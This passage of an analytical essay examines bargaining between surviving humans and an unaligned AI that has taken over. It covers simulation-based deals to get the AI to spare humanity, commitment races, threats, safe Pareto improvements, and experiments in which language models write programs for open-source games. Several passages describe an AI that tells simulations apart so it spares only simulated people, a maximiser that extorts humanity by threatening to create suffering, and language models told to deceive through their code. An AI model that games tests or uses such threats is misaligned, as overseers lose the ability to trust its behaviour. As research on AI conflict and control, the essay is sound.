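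Matolcsi replied that the young AI is just as ignorant. It can't tell whether its world really arose or was invented by survivors by mistake. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed, and that each of them simulates two that fail. An AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. The details it then learns, such as the strength of gravity and its creator's name, don't change the odds if they are equally likely whether or not it is simulated. Survivors could also avoid guessing by waiting until a real alien civilisation within their territory is about to launch an unaligned AI, and using that case instead of an invented one.

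While the two men were drawing up terms for a bet on the question, Soares withdrew his objection as "straightforwardly incorrect". He kept one qualification, that the AI must be unable to predict that simulated and real AIs differ in their values. So *m* matters when an AI can tell that survivors neglect goals like its own, but the fact that no survivor will ever guess its exact code is not enough on its own.

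Another commenter thought he had conceded too much, arguing that almost none of the histories survivors might simulate would match a real one exactly, so an AI that finds itself in a history favoured by physics should conclude that it is real. But the AI would have to know which histories physics favours, and Matolcsi saw no reason why an AI that had only just taken over would know this better than survivors with superintelligent help.

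### Whether enough branches survive

Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not believe that it succeeds in 20% of branches. As Soares pointed out, success or failure may already be nearly certain, and the outcome may look open only because people don't know enough to predict it. If the facts of computer science doom every civilisation like ours, no branch close to this one has anything to offer in a trade.

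He illustrated the point with a civilisation that could have survived only if 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone its way. Survivors would then occupy one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², and could hardly buy one star for the losers even if they gave up everything. (A star system at 10⁻²⁴ of the universe would put the limit nearer 80 events.)

The next table gives the share of the universe that survivors would have to exceed if they draw goals accurately. The AI either gives up one star system or is delayed by one year.

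| Fraction of branches that survive | To cover one star system | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% |
| One in a billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | more than everything |

The deal can still work at very poor odds if the AI gives up only the Earth by sparing it, but not if sparing it delays the AI by a year.

Matolcsi didn't believe that the odds were anywhere near one in 2⁷⁵, because small accidents can influence whether a war over Taiwan halts chip production or a government legalises a technology that produces cleverer researchers. He added that if quantum accidents over the past few decades could change the outcome by only 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's career could hardly matter either, because such accidents determined whether he was born. Greenblatt argued that if Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion,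 a single accident around the time of his conception changed the odds by that much, which is over a trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. He noted that one surviving branch in ten billion would still be a poor basis for trade.

Soares agreed that 75 quantum events would be plenty if they began 50 years ago, early enough to change who was born. If they began now, his best guess was that more than 75 would be needed, though he hadn't thought about it in detail and didn't regard the matter as decisive. He worried more about a trade-off between how likely people in other branches are to survive and how much they would care about us. People in branches that separated from ours recently regard us as nearly themselves, but they probably failed for the same reasons. Branches that separated long ago are more likely to include survivors, but those survivors have many more failed civilisations to care about and less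 reason to care about this one.

If facts about computer science alone determine whether humans survive, the only deal left is one across logical possibilities. An unaligned AI would have to honour a bargain with survivors who could not have existed. It would be in the same position as the maximiser that has already checked its digit of pi. An AI that gives no weight to impossible worlds would refuse.

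In May 2025 a forum post raised the question of whether civilisations that can rescue each other should make some of their choices at random. Suppose people have two alignment methods, exactly one of which works, and think there is a 60% chance that it is method A. If every branch uses A, either all of them survive or none do. If each branch tosses a quantum coin to choose, half are certain to survive, and those can rescue the other half by giving up only slightly more than *r*. The average chance of a good future drops from 60% to 50%, a heavy loss to anyone who cares about the total. People who mainly want someone to survive on every Earth might accept it.

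### Other buyers

Even if the surviving humans can offer the paperclip maximiser enough for a trade, someone else may offer it more. Soares imagined an AI in another lost branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its last planet into staples. Such an AI might also control more branches than the surviving humans do.

Matolcsi answered that an AI with linear values wouldn't give as much for a planet as people would give for the Earth. Two AIs with linear values and equally useful universes have nothing to trade, for the same reason that Alice's maximiser couldn't make a deal with a humanity whose values were linear. An AI that wants staples also has no special need for the Earth, because the maximiser has a universe of other planets to offer.

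A commenter described another kind of competition, in which an unaligned AI that has taken over runs its own simulations where young AIs do well by ignoring humanity. It could easily run more of them than the survivors could. Matolcsi replied that the number of simulations isn't the main sacrifice, and that the AI would have to give up more than the survivors do, with less reason to. The commenter concluded that simulations don't change the terms of an ordinary negotiation, in which humanity gets a share roughly in proportion to its chance of winning, but couldn't say whether that share would give humanity a billion years on Earth or only an hour.

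Some buyers may want people rather than planets. Soares thought aliens in the same universe were more likely than surviving humans to make the winning offer, for example by buying records of human brains. Some aliens might treat the people they restored kindly, but others would have their own purposes, so he expected the result to be strange more often than pleasant.

Kind aliens might also join an insurance pool, in which members who solve alignment give resources to the AIs of members who don't. Soares suspected that the premiums would be high, because members would tend to fail together. He added that a rich member could avoid dealing with the AI by simulating the lost civilisation at home. That would satisfy only people who think a copy of them in a distant computer would continue their lives. Keeping the people on Earth alive there would still require the AI's agreement.

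### What is left of shared source code

In these proposals, neither side reads the code of its actual partner, so a FairBot has no particular program to prove anything about. Survivors can read and run the AIs they create for the test, but those are samples from an estimated population. The unaligned AI knows even less about the survivors. It can draw on human history and whatever people wrote before they lost, including Matolcsi's post, which he published partly so that such an AI would find it.

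What remains is the link between what an AI does and what survivors do to AIs like it. Suppose survivors who draw the AI's goal pay with probability *h* if AIs of that kind spare their humans, and with probability *t* if they don't. Sparing humanity then gains the AI only the difference, so the condition becomes

*p*·*m*·(*h* − *t*)·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*r*.

If *p* is 0.1, *m* is 1 and survivors have only a 50% chance of keeping the promise, the amount they must offer doubles from 9*r* to 18*r*. If they also draw the goal half as often as they should, it doubles again to 36*r*. Ten planets for one would then be far too little. Even with perfect sampling, that offer works at *p* = 0.1 only if *h* − *t* is above 90%. Matolcsi calls ten a made-up number and would have survivors offer more as needed.

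An AI that can recognise simulations can defeat the test by sparing only simulated people. Survivors would then reward it whatever it did in reality, so *h* equals *t* and no reward is large enough to make it spare real people. This is the same problem as undetectable deviation in black-box testing, and it is why Matolcsi requires the AI to commit itself early, before it can tell simulations from reality.

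Nothing comparable makes the survivors keep their side of the deal. An unaligned AI in another branch can't observe whether they do, and its estimate of *h* reflects survivors in general, so the survivors in any one branch lose nothing by keeping their planets. They are in the same position as the person whom Omega asks for $100 in counterfactual mugging.

Matolcsi knew this and tried to bind himself with a public commitment. He feared that after a million safe years his future self would refuse to give up ten planets in return for one. A commenter replied that such a declaration doesn't bind a later self, any more than a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books binds the adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his wealth on action figures. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and argued that people today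 value each extra dollar less as they get richer, but future utilitarians might value every extra planet as much as the last, which would make even one part in 100 million a real sacrifice.

However, only a few of the survivors need to contribute resources to the deal. If survivors keep different values and control their own resources, those who care about the people in lost branches can contribute everything the deal requires without the others' consent. Contributions would stop only if everyone came to reject the deal, or if the other survivors forbade them.

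### Cooperation through correlation alone

In 2017 Oesterheld proposed a form of cooperation between distant agents that requires neither source code nor simulations. If the universe is large enough, or many branches are real, it probably contains many agents that reason much as you do but want different things. You can't identify any of them, but if you decide to give some weight to what they value, that is evidence that they, for the same reasons, give some weight to what you value. An agent that reasons evidentially can therefore do better by serving a compromise among all these agents' values, including its own, than by serving only its own.

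This argument extends the case for cooperating with a psychological twin to agents that are only similar and that nobody has met. The same inequality gives the minimum compensation an AI needs, with *h* − *t* replaced by the amount by which its decision to spare humanity raises its estimate of the probability that survivors will compensate it. If its decision raises that estimate by ten percentage points and *p* is 0.1, it needs more than 90*r*, even from survivors who sample perfectly. Matolcsi's simulations give a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate, but this link between the AI's decision and the survivors' does not.

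Correlation also doesn't let an agent exclude defectors. FairBot refuses to cooperate with a particular opponent that would defect, but an agent that acts on Oesterheld's argument helps a whole class of values, and may benefit AIs that hold those values but give nothing in return. To decide which values to help, the agent still has to estimate what its unseen partners want, so it again faces the problem of sampling goals.

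It is hard to say how strong the link is between humans and an unaligned AI. Matolcsi claimed that people's decision to pay was partly responsible for saving them, because others who think like them would decide the same way. Soares compared these people to a child who watches a fireman rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child's reasoning may overlap with the fireman's, but he deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi thought the comparison was fair if the rescuers belong to a civilisation that separated from ours long ago, but not if they are other versions of people now alive. Those versions would share memories and habits of thought with the people they were trying to save. An unaligned AI might share much less with either group.

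## Which division of the future to agree on

In his answer to Linsefors, cousin_it assumed that both AIs already know of a single best deal. Without that assumption, two AIs can read each other's code perfectly, trust it completely and still gain nothing from bargaining, because each holds out for a different share.

### Every profitable share is stable

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any payoffs the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest average payoff the others can hold it to. Cooper and colleagues call this a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a proof that a game has a very wide range of equilibria.

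According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem in 2010 for conditional commitments in general, not only computer programs.

In the coin example, suppose the coin is fair and humanity's value is the square root of its share. If an AI can only divide the universe it controls, the worst it can do to the other side is keep everything, so the minimax payoff is 0.5 for each. Any share for humanity between 25% and 50% gives both sides at least that, so every share in that range can be an equilibrium. For 30%, both sides submit programs that leave humanity 30% if the other would do the same, and otherwise keep everything. The same programs work for any other share in the range, such as 45%, with that number in place of 30%.

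The next table shows what happens if the two sides choose their numbers separately. The first figure in each pair is humanity's average value, and the second is the average fraction of the universe that becomes paperclips.

| | Maximiser insists on 30% for humanity | Maximiser insists on 45% for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI insists on 30%** | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Aligned AI insists on 45%** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.55 |

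Both sides prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In another equilibrium, each picks its number at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. They then fail to agree about two thirds of the time, and each does worse on average than under the deal it likes less.

The aligned AI could avoid a clash by accepting any share that beats having no deal. But the maximiser would see this policy in the aligned AI's code and offer 26%, which would raise humanity's average only from 0.50 to 0.51.

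The folk theorem for repeated games doesn't select an outcome either, which *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls a weak point. A contributor to the forum discussion *Which decision theory should we use?* described selecting an equilibrium as another name for bargaining. He thought forum members knew how to share gains fairly only in symmetric games and in games where players can freely transfer value to each other. The coin example is neither, because humanity and the maximiser value the universe differently and no currency is worth the same to both.

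### Formulas for a fair share

Economists have proposed general rules for choosing between possible deals. Under John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, the two sides choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Changing the units in which one side measures value doesn't change which outcome has the largest product, so the two sides don't need a common scale for comparing human lives with paperclips.

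If humanity gets a share *s* in both branches, it gains √*s* − 0.5 and the maximiser gains 0.5 − *s*. The product

(√*s* − 0.5)(0.5 − *s*)

is largest when 3*s* − √*s* − 0.5 = 0, which gives √*s* ≈ 0.608 and *s* ≈ 0.369. Humanity then gains about 0.11 and the maximiser about 0.13. Letting the share differ between branches wouldn't help, because equal shares give humanity the highest average for any given number of paperclips.

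The division depends heavily on how quickly humanity's returns diminish. If humanity's value is the fourth root of its share instead of the square root, it gains from any share above 1/16, and the Nash solution gives it a share of only about 0.235. The Nash solution gives less to a side that gets most of what it wants from a small share, because that side has more to lose if the talks fail.

Each side therefore has a reason to seem harder to satisfy than it is. If humanity's value is really the square root of its share *s*, but the maximiser believes it is *s* to the power of 3/4, the formula gives humanity 44.8% instead of 36.9%. If instead the maximiser convinces the aligned AI that its own value is the square of its share, humanity gets only 27.1%. If both deceptions succeed, humanity seems to need more than 39.7% and the maximiser seems unwilling to concede more than 29.3%, so the formula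 gives no deal.

Readable code makes outright lying harder but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. A designer can build a program that refuses any share below 45%, and anyone who reads the code will correctly conclude that it refuses. The program behaves the same way whether the refusal reflects what the designer wants or is a bargaining tactic.

### Committing before looking

This becomes more dangerous when AIs can bind themselves irrevocably. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, which leaves the other to swerve or crash, but if both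 do this at the same moment, they crash.

A maximiser can do the same by locking in a program that offers humanity 26% and nothing else. An aligned AI that reads this program averages 0.51 by accepting and 0.50 by refusing, so it accepts if it considers only the consequences from that point on. It would have done better to lock in a demand for 49% before it read anything, but if both sides lock in their demands this way, neither gets a deal.

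An AI moves first if it settles on its demand before learning the other AI's demand, regardless of which one settles earlier in time. Two AIs in different branches can therefore also race to move first. Even thinking carefully about the other AI can count as learning, since it may reveal what that AI will demand.

Kokotajlo worries that two AIs could each resolve, early on, to punish bullies, but define bullying slightly differently, then meet years later and go to war. For example, one might object to any demand above the Nash solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the coin example, the first rule gives humanity 36.92% of the universe and the second gives it 36.96%. If the maximiser insists on the first and the aligned AI insists on the second, they lose everything they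 would have gained from a bargain because they disagree about 0.04% of the universe.

Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence could make this mistake, because an AI gains by committing early and so may commit before it knows enough to see the danger. People rarely get trapped this way because they can't make themselves keep a drastic vow, but an AI only has to alter its code. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added that the post had held up well. He also wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than aligning AI.

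### Whether reading the code ends the race

An updateless AI might seem safe from this, because it never regrets learning something. Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that an updateless agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant to protect itself.

Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but he thought the difficulty was deciding in advance which facts should affect its actions. If the aligned AI's demand depends on the maximiser's, the two demands are more likely to be compatible, but the maximiser can exploit the dependence by asking for more. Which policy looks better to the AI depends on its starting beliefs, and no rule is right for all beliefs. Two updateless AIs with different starting beliefs can therefore commit to incompatible demands.

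Soto also questioned the assumption that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an AI improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Smarter AIs will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He saw no convincing argument that the first effect will outweigh the second.

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, works through the case where both AIs can read each other's programs and make binding conditional commitments. The aligned AI could try to avoid a clash in three ways:

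- It could read the maximiser's program before choosing its own. But the maximiser's program can demand more from anyone who looked first, since someone who looks is probably willing to adapt.
- It could choose a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash. But the maximiser's program can demand more from programs that do this.
- It could trust that both AIs reason alike and will settle on the same terms. But two AIs can share a decision theory and still differ in their evidence, their models of the situation and the shortcuts they take.

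An AI that is willing to take risks may therefore prefer to make a firm demand without looking. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni wrote that he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that he only disputes the usual arguments for expecting it. He doesn't claim that AIs must fail to agree or that failing would be rational.

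The third way works best for Alice's two AIs. They share a decision procedure, so they would probably choose the same formula, and cousin_it's assumption that the best deal is known is reasonable for them. That assumption is much less safe for AIs from different laboratories.

The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that AIs do not need to rush to make commitments. On this view, a commitment influences another AI only after that AI has learned of it by simulating the AI that made it. An AI can therefore delay the simulation, think for as long as it likes, and lock in a moderate demand before looking. If the other AI does the same, it gains nothing from an outrageous demand, because the first AI will see that demand too late to give in.

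Demands made without looking may still overlap a little, so the post adds a graded penalty. Two AIs divide a pie, and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own portion falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x* per cent, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

so *x* is 47. An overlap of two points costs each side three points compared with an even split, instead of the whole pie.

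The day after posting, the author put the chance that his solution works at only 75%, because an AI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while making its plans. Three days later, he reported a possibly fatal flaw: an AI could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, since such an opponent can't have issued the ultimatum to exploit it. But if AIs add it, binding oneself early and in ignorance becomes advantageous again. He still thought that graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

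Both the post and DiGiovanni expect AIs to commit to demands before they examine each other, but they disagree about whether those demands will be compatible. The post expects superintelligences to allow for each other's biases and meet near the middle. DiGiovanni doubts they could predict each other that well, since an AI's record in small dealings may be a poor guide to how it would act in a single negotiation over the future. I find his doubt more persuasive when the AIs have different origins.

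### Refusing greedy offers some of the time

An AI that insists on one exact share loses the deal over trivial differences, while one that accepts any offer encourages the other AI to demand more. It can avoid both problems by accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the other AI gains nothing by making them.

Suppose the aligned AI considers the Nash solution fair, so a fair deal gains the maximiser 0.131. The maximiser instead offers humanity 30%, which would gain it 0.20. If the aligned AI accepts with probability *q*, the maximiser gains 0.20 × *q* on average. It does worse than with a fair offer if

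*q* < 0.131/0.20 ≈ 0.65.

With *q* at 0.6, the greedy offer brings the maximiser only 0.12. Humanity still gains about 0.029 on average, whereas it would gain nothing if it always refused. Each side's average payoff is a sum over the two branches, so each AI can make its own random choice about whether to share, as long as its code commits it to the same probability as the other.

This rule almost eliminates the loss from Kokotajlo's disagreement between formulas. If the aligned AI thinks 36.96% is fair and the maximiser offers 36.92%, the aligned AI can accept 99.6% of the time without rewarding the lower offer.

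Larger disagreements still often prevent a deal. If the aligned AI thinks 45% is fair, the maximiser gains only 0.05 from a fair deal, so the aligned AI must accept a 30% offer with a probability below one in four. Both sides then lose the deal more than three times in four, even if the maximiser sincerely considers 30% fair. The rule also requires the aligned AI to know what the maximiser gains, which brings back the incentive to seem harder to satisfy.

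More fundamentally, the rule deters only an AI that took it into account before choosing its offer. If the maximiser is already committed, refusing 30% just leaves humanity with 0.50 instead of 0.55. A commenter on the 2025 post replied that refusal is meant to deter the earlier decision to make the AI unable to change its mind. If greedy negotiators often turned themselves into immovable ones, others would grow suspicious of all immovable negotiators and refuse more often. This works only if the earlier negotiator anticipates the refusal, at least roughly, and the aligned AI is updateless or bound in advance, so that it will refuse an offer that is better than nothing.

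### Threats in place of offers

In the cases discussed so far, an AI whose offer fails keeps its own universe. But a maximiser that reads the aligned AI's code could also look for a threat that would work. Unlike refusing an offer, refusing a threat leaves the other side worse off than if nobody had approached it, and the threatener usually has to use resources to carry the threat out.

Suppose the maximiser could use a little of its universe to create suffering that humanity considers one fifth as bad as a whole flourishing universe is good. If it did, humanity's average would fall from 0.5 to

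0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4.

The maximiser could then demand a fraction *g* of the aligned AI's universe in return only for doing no harm. Agreeing would leave humanity with 0.5 × √(1 − *g*), which is above 0.4 for any *g* below 36%. Humanity's minimax payoff is now 0.4 instead of 0.5, so this extortion is also a possible equilibrium under the folk theorem. Readable code can therefore support a deal that leaves humanity with less than the 0.5 it would have with no deal.

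The 2025 post describes a similar case. People with an aligned superintelligence simulate a paperclip maximiser to study it, and find that it is talking to them. It warns that something like it exists elsewhere, will one day simulate them, and will torture them if they haven't been making paperclips. They check its code and see that the warning is sincere. The post proposes committing, before simulating anything, never to give in and to answer any harm with half as much harm.

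In the coin example, the aligned AI has no way to retaliate. It already makes no paperclips when it keeps everything, and it can't reach the maximiser's branch to destroy any there. Zero paperclips is the worst outcome for an AI that only counts paperclips, whereas one that cares about suffering can end up with something worse than nothing. Since the aligned AI can't deter threats by making its own, it has to rely on not giving in to them.

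The proof-based programs described earlier already do this. They check only whether the other AI would deliver the agreed share, so a maximiser that reads their code can see that threats will gain it nothing. But a maximiser that expected most AIs to give in could have bound itself to a threat before reading the code, and a policy of never yielding wouldn't stop it from carrying out that threat. A comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, raises this objection.

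### Replacing the worst outcomes

A safe Pareto improvement is meant to limit the damage when bargaining fails, without first settling who should have won. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if it leaves nobody worse off whatever strategies the players would otherwise have used, even if it brings no gain in some cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea for people who send delegates to play on their behalf. Two countries on the brink of war over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery for it instead, giving each side the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the war.

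DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct such improvements with renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which bargains as its designer likes, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
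2. It works out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If both replacement rules name the same outcome instead, it plays its part in that outcome.
4. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their employers in one of three slots. Each employer values their favourite slot at 3 and the other two at 1, but the first prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. This can happen because each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite, expecting the other to yield. If a rule replaces any clashing choices with slot 3, both employers get 1 when the assistants disagree.

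Unlike a program that lowers its demand when there is a clash, a renegotiation program doesn't reward an opponent for demanding more. DiGiovanni notes that it changes its behaviour only if the opponent would have made the same demands of its default, so it won't renegotiate with an opponent that asks for more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will be willing to use *some* renegotiation program if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it.

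The two sides still have to name the same replacement, which is itself a bargaining problem. As a partial solution, the paper lets each program list a set of acceptable replacements and adjust that set to the opponent's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. Under further assumptions about what players believe, each side is guaranteed at least its payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome (one that no other outcome improves on for both). In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each side.

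In the coin example, this guarantee is no better than having no deal. Even if only divisions that give humanity between 25% and 50% are considered, humanity's worst efficient outcome is a 25% share for itself, and the maximiser's is a 50% share for humanity. Each leaves that side with an average of 0.5, the same as no deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can fail to do better than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. So if one AI demands that humanity get 30% and the other demands 45%, they may still gain nothing over having no deal.

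Renegotiation is more useful against threats. Suppose creating the suffering would use 2% of the maximiser's universe. If the aligned AI refuses the maximiser's demand and the maximiser carries out its threat, humanity averages 0.40 and the maximiser 0.49. If both programs replace that outcome with one in which each AI keeps its own universe and harms nobody, both average 0.50. They can do this without agreeing on what a fair share would have been.

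However, the maximiser will accept this only if it doesn't weaken the threat. The aligned AI's default has to decide whether to give in as if the threatened suffering would really happen. If the aligned AI refuses more often because it knows that renegotiation will protect it, the maximiser does better without a replacement rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players respond to a renegotiation program exactly as they would to its default. They also assume that programs can read each other exactly and recognise a renegotiation program by its form, so two designers who write the clause differently could face CliqueBot's problem. And both sides must include the clause before they commit, because a maximiser that has irrevocably bound itself to carry out a threat can't add it later.

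## Language models in games with visible code

Nobody can test the bargain itself, but since 2013 people have run games in which programs read each other's code, and language models now write some of these programs. In all of these experiments, both players exist and play for points, so a player that shares can get something back, unlike an AI that already controls the future. None of them matches a player with humanity's values against one that wants something else. They mostly test the narrower question of whether players can recognise a conditional cooperator and respond to it sensibly.

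### Two forum tournaments

In 2013 the LessWrong user AlexMennen held a tournament for programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once against each opponent. Each program received the other's source code and had ten seconds to choose. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defecting.

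Luck greatly affected this ranking, since three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner fell to third, behind two programs that nearly always defected. One cooperated only with unconditional cooperators. The other imitated its opponents. Its author expected plenty of mutual cooperation, but it defected every time in the official run.

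Most of the programs that tried to use the opponent's code used it badly. Some ran the opponent to see what it would do, but a program that chooses at random can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used the language's standard command for running code. The lowest-scoring program searched the opponent's code for particular words, and would have cooperated with a simple program that always defected but didn't contain those words.

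The top scorer won half a bitcoin, so entrants had a reason to lower others' scores as well as raise their own. The two AIs in the bargain care only about how well their own values do, so the tournament is weak evidence about what they would choose. It does show how hard it was for people to write programs that could correctly analyze each other's code.

*Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* introduced the second tournament, which had matches of 100 rounds and let programs simulate their opponents. Eleven programs entered, and the organiser ran the contest 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated the opponent to work out whether it would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

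Repetition can explain much of this cooperation, but not in the last round, when no later punishment is possible. A program that simulates its opponent can predict a defection in that round and punish it in advance. The bargain between the aligned and unaligned AI has only one round, so they would have to rely entirely on predicting each other this way.

### Predicting what a program will do

Language models can read a program without running it, which avoids some of the problems of 2013. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check the answers.

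OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 87.6% correctly. Some weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned in writing before answering, with Mistral Small going from 40.2% to 79.7%. Names in the code made little difference to the best models. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string, o4-mini still got 84.2% right. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

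If these figures carried over to the bargain, they would be good enough for it. If each AI recognised both honest programs and cheats 88% of the time, then by the inequality for imperfect detection, the aligned AI would need to catch only about 71% of cheating maximisers to make the 60/40 deal stable.

But the test was much easier than the one the aligned AI would face. The programs weren't written to fool a language model, and the longest had 278 lines. The question was also how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which doesn't show how it would treat the AI reading it.

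### The programs that models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. At every stage, both models wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played the game. The programs could read each other's current code as they played. Before writing its next program, each model saw its opponent's code from the previous stage, but not the plan behind it.

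The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers gave the models three kinds of instruction:

- Payoff maximisers had to score as many points as possible.
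- Cooperative maximisers had to do so while cooperating where they could and avoiding deception.
- Deceptive maximisers could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

Every kind of model generally scored best against cooperative maximisers, which the other two kinds exploited moderately. The deceptive models didn't score much better than their opponents, even though they made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints at all often. GPT-4o classified these tactics, and it could read the models' private plans as well as their code.

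In the Coin Game, one deceptive model faced an opponent that followed a simple rule for choosing which coin to chase. The model planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule. The finished program does predict the opponent's step, but it contains neither the decoy nor the comment (the instructions for writing the code had banned comments), so the prediction is clearly visible in the code.

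This program also never reads its opponent's current code. It relies on the rule from the opponent's previous program, so it would predict wrongly if the opponent had changed its rule. More generally, programs made the most use of the opponent's current code in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to their opponents, but mostly between stages. Only 9.9% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's last submission. During play, the programs responded to the opponent's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

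So most of the cooperation in this experiment could have arisen without visible code. Tit-for-tat needs only a record of past moves. Two AIs that divide the future only once wouldn't have that record. The experiment also guarantees that the code a player shows is the code that runs. The models can't override their programs during a game, and nobody has to inspect the models' own weights.

### Which instructions survive

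Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which a kind of model becomes more common when it scores above average, to see which of the three kinds would last. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers completely replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive models. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative maximisers was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive maximisers.

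In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the theory, visible code doesn't lead to a single outcome. But the three kinds differ in the instructions the researchers gave the models, and a deceptive maximiser may still cooperate most of the time. Likewise, the takeover by payoff maximisers doesn't show how often they left each other's coins alone.

In a smaller experiment, researchers asked two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating on the text. This is a looser version of CliqueBot's test. The programs searched each other's code for patterns and then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

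This is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much comparing code contributed. The instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if the code was inconclusive, and two programs that did only that would cooperate every time. A program that cooperates whenever it finds a few familiar patterns is also easy to exploit, because a defector can include the same patterns. DeepSeek's programs played only against other programs written to the same instructions, so they never faced that problem.

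### Strategies written in English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short documents in ordinary English instead of program code. Each player is a document that explains when it would share. In each round, one player is the dictator and can either split 60 units equally or keep them all. The other player can do nothing. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's document requires.

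This experiment is the closest to Alice's coin toss, because only one side has anything to give in each round. Glass notes that the results also apply to the average payoff from a single round chosen at random. The value of *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Keeping everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, while sharing gives each side 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other side's by about five times as much.

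Each of nine documents played the other eight and a copy of itself, in both roles. The table gives each document's rules, its total score, how many of the nine it shared with, and how many shared with it.

| Strategy | Shares with | Gave | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | cooperators that aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
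| **Chivalry** | anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | anyone who follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | anyone whose copies would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | anyone whose decision depends on the other player | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
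| **Generous** | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Dictators shared in 55 of the 81 rounds. If the documents were hidden, a dictator's choice could not affect how others treated it, so it would always do better by keeping everything. When the documents are visible, Selfish comes last because only Generous shares with it.

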